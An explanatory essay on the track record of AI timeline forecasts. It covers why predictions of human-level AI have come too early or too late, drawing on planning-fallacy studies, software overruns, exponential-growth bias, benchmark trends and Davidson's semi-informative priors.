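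The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) divides the essay into eight major predictions and finds three on track, one wrong and four still undecided. The wrong prediction was that freely available AI models would fall far behind.

### From test scores to human-level AI

Someone can predict test scores accurately and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected it by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. Forecasters can also agree about future scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland put AGI around 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expected it to take several decades. Epoch AI attributes much of their disagreement to different views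 of how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

RE-Bench tests AI on problems from AI research, and by the end of 2025 AI had passed its human baseline. But each problem is self-contained and has a clear score, while researchers at an AI company work on many things at once in programs with millions of lines of code. Passing the baseline therefore doesn't show when AI could run a research project. Sales are better evidence that people find AI useful, and they grew faster than even the AI Digest's forecasters expected. But customers pay for many tools that can't replace a worker.

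The Forecasting Research Institute compared 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and found almost no correlation, so accuracy over two or three years was little guide to whose long-range view to trust. The tournament's closest question to whether AGI would arrive was whether Bostrom would say by 2030 that it exists. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

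## Why dates have come too early

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Markram said in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain in ten years, and after seventeen nobody has done it. Both men knew their subjects well, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Psychologists have found that people underestimate how long their own work will take even when the work is familiar, and critics of AI have offered further reasons specific to AI.

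### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested it by asking 37 psychology students at a Canadian university when they would finish their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate, plus dates for if everything went as well or as badly as it could.

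| Forecast | Average predicted wait | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, excluding those of four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The forecasts had some value, since students who predicted they would take longer did take longer. But fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date.

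In another experiment, students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their remarks were plans for doing the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past projects. When the researchers asked about an earlier delay, the students tended to blame temporary causes specific to that project. They were less likely to explain their friends' delays this way.

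Remembering past delays didn't help by itself. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who first recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished predicted 5.3 days on average and took 6.3, not much better than students who recalled nothing (5.5 and 6.8). A third group also worked out which date their usual habits implied and described a plausible way they might finish then. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, but their individual forecasts missed by as much as everyone else's. Their average was right only because more of their forecasts were too late, which offset the ones that were too early.

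Students who predicted how long another student's assignment would take made the opposite mistake. They saw that student's own prediction, along with the student's plans or past record, and expected the assignment to take 8.5 days when it took 6.8.

Published AI predictions show a similar split, with the earliest dates coming from people who worked on general intelligence themselves. Turing's estimate for his sixty programmers also assumed that nothing would go wrong, since it required that none of their work would be thrown away. But unlike the students, who ignored their record on similar work, Simon had no earlier human-level AI on which to base an estimate.

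The size of the error is another problem for this explanation. The students took 1.6 times as long as they predicted. Turing's forecast, on the strict reading of his test, took 1.5 times as long as he allowed, about the same ratio. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long as he allowed. He also predicted machines that could do any human work within twenty years, and sixty-six years have already passed without them. Something besides ordinary bad planning must have gone wrong in Simon's forecasts.

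### Late software

Large software projects are a closer comparison, because they involve teams, budgets and parts that nobody has built before. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen) found that 60 to 80% of projects needed more work or time than planned. It also warns against the Standish Group consultancy's much-quoted average cost overrun of 89%, since other surveys found 30 to 40%. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) puts the average overrun at about 30% and reports little improvement since the 1980s.

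An average overrun of 30% can include a few disasters. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares planned and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its managers had planned, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their planned amount. The worst overrun was on a small project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

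Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedules for only 962 projects, but these show a long tail too. Their fitted curve implies that, of the projects that ran more than 8% late, about a quarter took over twice as long as planned and one in twenty took over four times as long. Actual delays were probably worse, because they had no data on cancelled projects.

They suspect that the tail comes from links between parts. They simulated a project with 300 components, let one overrun by a random amount, and passed the overrun on to every component that depended on it. Usually the effect was small, but occasionally many other components relied on the one that overran, and the whole project's cost multiplied.

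By these standards, Simon's fourfold delay is unusual but not extraordinary. His project was also harder than most of the others, which used known methods.

### Why typical times don't add up

Suppose AI needs five advances, one after another, and a forecaster correctly judges the median time for each to be 4 years. Adding these medians gives 20 years, which is too short an estimate for the total.

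Assume that each step follows a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1, meaning that the logarithm of its duration follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A step then has an 8% chance of taking less than one year and an 8% chance of taking more than 16. A very quick step saves three or four years, while a very slow one costs at least twelve, so good luck can't make up for bad luck. The average length of a step is 4 × √e, or about 6.6 years. For the whole project:

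- the medians of the steps add up to 5 × 4 = 20 years
- the median of the total is about 28 years
- the average of the total is 5 × 6.6 = 33 years

The chance of finishing within 20 years is only about one in four, although the forecaster judged every step correctly.

If the project needs a sixth step of the same kind that nobody listed, the median total rises to about 35 years, and the chance of finishing within 20 years falls to about one in eight.

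Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, used the same model to explain late software. In one public set of project records, he found that the median task took exactly as long as programmers had estimated, but the average task took 1.81 times as long as estimated. He concludes that programmers are good at guessing medians but go wrong when they add them up. He calls it "a big if" whether his model is right. The model also treats delays as independent, though he thinks related delays would lead to similar conclusions. But in the extreme case where a single cause, such as a shortage of money, slowed every step in the same proportion, adding the medians would give the correct median for the whole project.

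A sigma of 1 is reasonable for AI. The gaps between the main steps from the first model of a neural network to ChatGPT were 15, 28, 26, 5 and 5 years, which gives a sigma of about 0.85. But almost no early forecasters published a list of steps with a time for each, so nobody can show that Simon or Minsky made this mistake.

There is better evidence that forecasters left out steps. Nobody in 1957 could have listed backpropagation as a step. Sandberg and Bostrom did list the stages of copying a brain, but they had no date for turning a scan into a working model, and work stalled at that stage. Jørgensen recommends checklists because they help software companies remember activities they tend to forget, but checklists are based on finished projects, and AI forecasters had no finished project to draw on.

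### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out another mistake, which he called the first-step fallacy, where a researcher counts success on a simplified problem as partial success on the whole one. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, compares this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to a monkey climbing a tree and reporting progress towards landing on the moon.

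The fallacy is tempting because the simplified version can work perfectly. Suppose a program plans by trying every possible sequence of actions, with ten actions to choose from at each point. It has to check only 1,000 sequences to plan three actions, but a trillion to plan twelve. A three-action demonstration would show no problem, even though the same program is useless for the longer plan. A 1982 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes blamed this "combinatorial explosion" for AI's earlier disappointments.

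Chess was the most tempting first step. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser also quotes, many young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding the essence of great chess would reveal the core of human thought. If they had been right, a computer chess champion by 1967 would have meant that most of the work was done. But when Deep Blue did win, its methods didn't help build a machine that could hold a conversation.

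Names can make a first step look bigger than it is. The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, makes the same complaint about the names of tests. Machines had beaten people on several tests of "reading comprehension", but some did so by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions, and they were much worse than people at reading in general.

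The first-step fallacy explains the dates of 1957 to 1970 better than bad planning does.

Later progress has weakened the fallacy as a general argument against AI, though. Dreyfus wrote in 2012 that there was no reason to think AI was making progress, or even that it was possible, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest the same year. Mitchell listed GPT-3 alongside Deep Blue among the systems that people had hailed as steps towards general intelligence. Later language models with much the same design have passed Turing's five-minute test and proved major theorems, so the enthusiasts were at least partly right about GPT-3. A useful check is whether a method keeps working as the problem gets harder. Language models have so far done much better on this check than the planning programs of the 1960s, which failed it.

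### Moravec's paradox

Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This contrast is called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had about a billion years to improve animals' senses and movements, while deliberate reasoning is recent. We see and walk so well that we don't notice how much work it takes.

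Programmers have to write down rules, which is easy for the way a bishop moves in chess but hard for recognising your mother, because nobody can state how they do it. Simon thought this didn't matter much. "Everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level," he said, and recognising her takes roughly that long. A forecaster who believes him will leave a large part of the job out of the estimate. Simon did give physical skills some weight, since in 1960 he expected people to keep their advantage over machines in rough surroundings.

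Mitchell argues that AI researchers were still making this mistake in the 2010s. Her examples have had mixed fortunes since 2021:

- Conversation was one of the things she said came easily to people and were among the hardest for machines. Language models now do it well enough to pass as human.
- Self-driving cars had missed their 2020 deadlines. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several large cities, but a car that can drive itself anywhere is still missing.
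- Housekeeping robots have held up better as an example, because machines still do far less physical work than mental work.
- Charades, which she borrowed from Gary Marcus, needs acting as well as language, so success in conversation doesn't settle it.

She also criticised Geoffrey Hinton for predicting that computers would understand documents at a human level once networks grew from billions of connections to roughly the brain's trillions. She thought this ignored the role of the body in human thought. Language models have no body but now do well on tests of understanding long texts, so Hinton's prediction looks better than her criticism.

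Another of her examples shows how hard it is to apply the paradox consistently. She counts translation among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines, but in 1966 machine translation was so hard that the US government stopped funding it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox and that it can't predict which problems will be hard for AI. He thinks it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers consider worth working on. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* attributes the paradox to which examples people remember. Adding single digits is easy for both people and computers, and forecasting world politics is hard for both, but nobody repeats those examples because they aren't surprising. A proper test would need a list of tasks chosen without knowing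 how hard they are for people or computers.

These are good objections to treating the paradox as a law of nature, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that people can't write rules for skills they can't describe. That claim explains why hand-written programs for vision and language disappointed their makers for decades. The difficulty of writing rules mattered less once machines could learn from examples, so it explains Minsky's date better than Musk's.

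### Money and attention

A simpler explanation is that predicting early dates helps researchers get funding. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, acknowledged in the 1982 Fortune article that researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was hard to get. Newspapers also contributed by publicizing ambitious predictions. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence".

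Jørgensen's review of software projects gives the best evidence that incentives matter. Underestimates are common when companies bid against one another for a contract, but they disappear when a company writes software for its own use, and estimates may then even be too high. Bidding can produce underestimates even when every company is honest. Suppose a job will take ten months, and five companies estimate 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their average is right, but the client picks the company that said 8, and the project runs 25% over. Economists call this the winner's curse. Funders and journalists who prefer bold proposals may select AI forecasts the same way, and the Human Brain Project could be an example.

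Incentives may not explain what people privately believed. Buehler and colleagues tested a version of this explanation with 104 students, who had no grant to win. Some were told in advance that the researchers would check their predictions, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students were over 70% sure of meeting their dates, but only about 40% did.

The AI founders also seem to have meant what they said. Good was open about how thin the evidence for perceptrons was, and McCarthy later admitted that AI had proved harder than expected, which someone who had only been promoting it would be unlikely to do. Claude Shannon's sincerity is harder to judge. He was cautious in front of other experts in 1961, but Mitchell quotes him from a film of the same year confidently expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. He may have adjusted his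 remarks to his audience, or he may have had a lower standard for robots than for minds.

AI Impacts estimates that the effect of publication is less than a decade, which is too small to explain an error of forty years. Incentives can also discourage predictions. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications, and few researchers then would have gained by announcing a date. Money and attention probably explain which early dates became famous better than they explain why anyone believed them. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field, which would bias even researchers' private estimates.

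### Whether the bias has lasted

All these explanations depend on there being a persistent error to explain. The founders may instead have made reasonable but wrong guesses about something nobody understood.

Muehlhauser's history partly supports this view. He found only one period, from 1956 to 1973, in which prominent researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades, whereas Mitchell describes repeated cycles of overconfidence and disappointment. Muehlhauser also points out that people in the 1950s and 1960s had less reason to distrust experts. Governments were paying for long-range forecasting, and most of the research showing how badly experts forecast came later.

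The number of failed dates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose five founders each gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 1985. If their reasons were independent, the chance of 1985 passing without AI would be only 1 in 32. If they all relied on the same assumption, such as that existing methods would work on bigger problems, the chance would be 1 in 2. The founders knew one another and used similar methods, so their failed forecasts are closer to a single shared mistake than to several independent ones.

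This defence works for the dates but not for the confidence behind them.

Good's first range, 13 to 30 years, was too narrow for a machine that nobody knew how to design. Jørgensen reports that in software, too, the ranges people call 90% certain are consistently too narrow. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's critique, and found that experts on every side were generally overconfident. McCarthy avoided this fault by giving a range of "five to 500 years", and Pierce, who had heard the optimists' case in 1961, declined to name a date.

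Anyone who believes that the bias has lasted could correct for it by stretching every new forecast. The thesis students took 1.6 times as long as they expected, and stretching Legg's 2011 forecast by the same factor would move it from 2028 to about 2039. But in the computer-assignment experiment, removing the average bias didn't make individual forecasts more accurate. Stretching the 2021 forecasts for the MATH test would have made them worse, because by the middle of 2022 AI had nearly reached the score predicted for 2025.

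## Why other dates have come too late

In August 2021, professional forecasters expected AI to take almost four years to solve half the problems on the MATH test, and it took ten months. The planning fallacy can't explain this error, because it makes predicted dates too early. Psychologists have found another bias that makes them too late, and AI forecasters have also had reasons for caution, some of them good.

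### Guessing at exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of such a series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. As Timmers and Wagenaar reported in 1977 in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, most people who saw numbers answered as if the exponent, which sets the rate of growth, were about a fifth of its true size. Most who saw a graph answered as if it were about a twenty-fifth.

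Take an index that reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each value is about *e* (2.718) times the one before, so the value for 1980 is:

148 × *e*⁵ ≈ 22,000

Someone who uses a fifth of the exponent multiplies by *e* only once in those five years and answers about 400, while someone who uses a twenty-fifth of it answers about 180.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a 1978 study by Wagenaar and Timmers, found that seeing more of a series doesn't improve people's forecasts. Forecasts do improve when the series is inverted, so that population growth, for example, appears as a falling number of square miles per person. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave falling series to students in Utrecht, the typical student used more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter were about right. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*,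 a 2021 experiment with 122 people, the underestimates were largest on graphs with ordinary linear scales. AI researchers often plot trends on logarithmic scales, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, so they may be less prone to underestimating growth than the students were.

The coronavirus pandemic prompted more experiments. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 students at Swiss universities that a country had 974 cases and that the number was growing by 26% a day or doubling every three days, which are nearly the same rate. Without a calculator, some students had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million.

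| How the question described growth | Median guess: cases after 30 days | Median guess: days until 1 million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 30 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 30 |
| True answer | about 1 million | 30 |

Students asked for a number of cases gave answers that were far too low, but the median answer from students asked for a time was exactly right. Exponential growth bias should therefore make people underestimate how capable AI will be in a given year more than it makes them predict late dates, and forecasts of human-level AI are usually dates. The bias fits the MATH contest, which asked for scores in particular years. It doesn't explain well why AI researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. The students also knew the growth rate, which AI forecasters have to estimate.

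People can also get the recent past wrong, which would give them a bad estimate of the rate. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the early days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46%. In another of the paper's studies, participants learned that cases were doubling every three days and estimated the total after 15 days. Those who first worked out the values at three-day intervals gave final estimates 2.7 times as high as those who went straight to the answer.

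Few people seem to notice this weakness in themselves. In an experiment with money at stake, *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy. Still, the bias doesn't affect every forecast of technology. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI also expected carbon-capture machines to spread much faster than the machines actually did.

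### Guessing between two trends

Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid in 30 days if it cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The answer is about 986,000, but the median guess from students who saw these percentages was 8,600. A modest difference in growth rates soon produces a very large difference in results, and AI forecasters in early 2025 had to choose between two such rates. METR's time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the long run, but about every four months recently.

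| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Time to grow 23-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6-fold | 32 months |
| 5.5 months | 10-fold | 25 months |
| 4 months | 23-fold | 18 months |

A forecaster who can't tell which trend will hold may sensibly choose a doubling time of 5.5 months. If the faster trend continues, the forecast for 18 months ahead will be less than half the true value, but the predicted date for 23-fold growth will be only seven months late.

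Todd says this is a large part of what went wrong with his own forecasts, which were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had the causes right. In March 2025 he named four sources of progress that he expected to last until 2028:

- larger initial training runs
- reinforcement learning
- more computing time for each answer
- software that lets a model work as an agent

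All four have kept working so far, but his numbers for them were too low. He also underestimated the chance that progress would speed up again.

Expecting a fast trend to slow down is often reasonable, because a short run of rapid progress may come from luck or from a single improvement that nobody can repeat. Cotra had a similar reason in 2020 for assuming slow progress in algorithms, but that assumption caused the largest error in her forecast. Many forecasts from early 2025 depended on whether the same faster trend would last, so their errors are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent errors would be.

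Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a test more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He hadn't fully appreciated that it can be as big an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

Scores can't keep doubling past 100%, so it is better to count the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. If the odds double at regular intervals, a score that starts at 2% goes through these values:

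2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91%

The first two doublings add only six percentage points, while the three that raise the score from 25% to 72% add 47. Real scores are less regular, but steady improvement can still look like stagnation followed by a sudden leap. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the 2021 contest began, so a forecaster who counted percentage points would have seen little progress to extrapolate.

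The same curve flattens near the top. By the time of the AI Digest survey, the best system had already scored 72% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, and each doubling adds less at that level. Some respondents still expected the rapid gains that usually come once scores begin to climb, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven points too high.

### How much the failed predictions should count

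People who know how badly the early forecasts did may add decades to new ones. Nobody has measured how common this overcorrection is, but a simple model can estimate how much correction the failures justify.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who learns each year only how much work and computing power have gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036.

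He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *N* sunrises in a row, the rule puts the chance of another at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as if the observer had seen one extra success and one extra failure. If each year of AI research counts as a trial, 64 years without AGI give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which hardly anyone would expect of an ambitious research project.

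Davidson therefore let the starting chance vary:

chance of success next year = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance in the first year of research, *n* is the number of failed years so far, and *v* controls how much each failure counts. (Laplace's rule has *N* = 2 and *v* = 1.) To choose *N*, Davidson looked at other kinds of ambitious research. He listed 11 major scientific and technological advances, for example, with a median completion time of 75 years. He considered these comparisons weak, and settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for *N*, with 300 as his central estimate. If *v* is 1, the chance in the year after 64 failures is:

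1/(300 + 64) = 1/364

It falls slightly with each further failure, so the chance of 16 more years without AGI is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 96%

That leaves a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. In this calculation, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Anyone who gives AGI a much lower chance must have another reason, such as a belief that the problem was always going to take many centuries. *When will we realise artificial general intelligence?*, an essay from the same year, used the model to answer people who say that if AGI were possible, it would already exist.

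The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Davidson got 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted percentage increases in research work, and 15% when he counted increases in computing power. The last figure was higher because he expected computing power to grow fast enough to fit many more trials into the years before 2036. His overall estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%.

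A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the model useless because AI research has no clear "first trial". Davidson agreed that a series of separate attempts is unrealistic, but argued that his results came mainly from the numbers he put in. He also tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the yearly chances in the two versions were within a factor of two, because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps are left, and it might be only one.

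The more serious limitation is that Davidson's model deliberately excludes all evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is improving. If AGI doesn't exist at the end of 2026, the formula gives a chance of 1 in 370 for 2027, slightly lower than the 1 in 364 for 2021, although AI has learned to converse, write software and prove mathematical theorems in the meantime. Davidson suspected that the model's near-term chances were too high, since the AI of 2021 was so far from AGI. He meant its output as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, and there is now a great deal of it. The 8% estimate runs to 2036, and even if AGI arrives by then, that single event can't show that 8% was unreasonable in 2021.

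### Birds and aeroplanes

Many late dates depended on the belief that people must understand the brain before they can match it. Allen and Greaves rejected Kurzweil's date of 2045 mainly for this reason. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) in effect compared Allen and Greaves to someone in the late nineteenth century who studied birds and concluded that flying machines were far off. Birds flap their wings, adjust to tiny eddies in the air and soar long distances without effort, and nobody then knew how they did it. People built aeroplanes without that knowledge, though the planes didn't flap their wings and used energy much less efficiently than birds.

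Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have made the brain complicated and efficient even if a simple, wasteful design could do the same work. A brain ten times as large would use ten times as much energy and make birth even more difficult. A childhood ten times as long would give predators more time to kill the child. Evolution therefore favoured instincts and specialised circuits, while an engineer can use a bigger machine and more data. On this view, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence of how hard AI is to build.

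He had guessed that early aircraft were limited by their engines' power-to-weight ratio. A research assistant collected figures for old engines and found that the engines matched bird muscle on this measure at about the time of the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903. More power also made the design problem easier. An engine a hundred times as powerful wouldn't have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work, but it would have allowed much cruder designs than the Wrights' to fly.

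*Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* uses the same history to argue for learning from nature. The Wrights studied birds at length, used simple models of lift, and tested their ideas in wind tunnels and gliders. Kokotajlo accepts that insight and experiment mattered, but thinks they determined who invented the aeroplane, not the decade in which it was invented.

Kokotajlo's graph partly answers Yudkowsky, who had used aeroplanes to argue that a trend in engines can't show when people will learn to build an aeroplane. But Kokotajlo chose his measure knowing when aeroplanes had arrived. A forecaster in 1880 would have had to choose engine power per unit of weight from many possible measures, just as a forecaster today has to decide whether computing power is the right one. The data are also incomplete, and many of the steam-engine figures include the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo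 calls the case weak evidence and would like someone to study other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

Kokotajlo's argument is more useful as a test for objections. Someone who says that AI lacks a feature of the brain also has to show that AI needs it and that engineers won't soon supply it. Kokotajlo tried to build such a case from the fact that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. There is plenty of data for driving trucks, but very little for running a company or leading an army. A slow learner would make serious mistakes in those jobs, and the world might change before it had learned enough. Decades of research haven't closed the gap, and making networks larger may not close it either.

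He thought this was a good argument but wasn't persuaded, because he suspected someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible one about energy efficiency or flight control. His doubts now look justified in mathematics, because language models have proved major theorems while still needing far more text than a person reads. But nobody has shown a machine that can run a large company unaided, so the argument could still be right about that kind of work.

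### Problems that seemed to need a new idea

A forecaster may also conclude that AI can't pass a hard test without a new kind of insight. Todd made this mistake about mathematics. He expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having original ideas. This was one reason he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. But thousands of copies of one OpenAI model proved two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem within days.

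Epoch AI found similar reasoning among the few dozen people who explained their answers to the AI Digest survey. The median forecast for Cybench, the test of hacking skills, was much too low, and some respondents described how hard the problems were but didn't extrapolate from existing scores. Many also doubted that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and chemical weapons, because they thought AI would struggle to invent a new threat. They may have been right about that, but OpenAI's rules also allowed a high rating for a model that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

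AI still needs some new ideas, even with more computing power. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new method as well as a way to use more computing power, and in Owen and Bye's experiment, two strong models with thousands of hours of GPU time failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. But the difficulty of a problem is weak evidence that AI needs a new idea to solve it, unless existing methods have stopped improving on it.

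### Whether the tests exaggerate progress

AI can beat a forecast on a test without getting much closer to human-level AI. Developers choose which results to announce, and they train their models with particular tests in mind. Anthropic, for example, often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise scores on it. Forecasts also mostly cover subjects in which AI has already started to improve, because a test on which every system scores zero for years attracts little interest.

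However, training for tests doesn't explain which forecasts came too late. Respondents to the AI Digest survey knew that companies were working hard on SWE-bench Verified, allowed for this, and predicted too high a score. Their forecasts were furthest below the actual result on Cybench, where many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, which might suggest a dangerous ability to attack computers.

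The objection is stronger when applied to what a high score means. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI cuts that time to almost nothing. The other 60% remains, so the programmer can work at most 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6), however well AI does on coding tests. A remark by Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, fits this pattern. He wrote that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late.

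Epoch AI thinks its survey results largely support Patel, except on revenue, which grew much faster than respondents expected. By contrast, AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 is harder to dismiss as a product of test selection, because mathematicians chose the problem long before AI existed and no developer could train a model on the answer. But a computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can learn from clear feedback and discard its failed attempts. Much other work, such as managing a hospital or raising a child, has no such check, so a forecast that was decades too late about mathematics may be much less wrong about that work.
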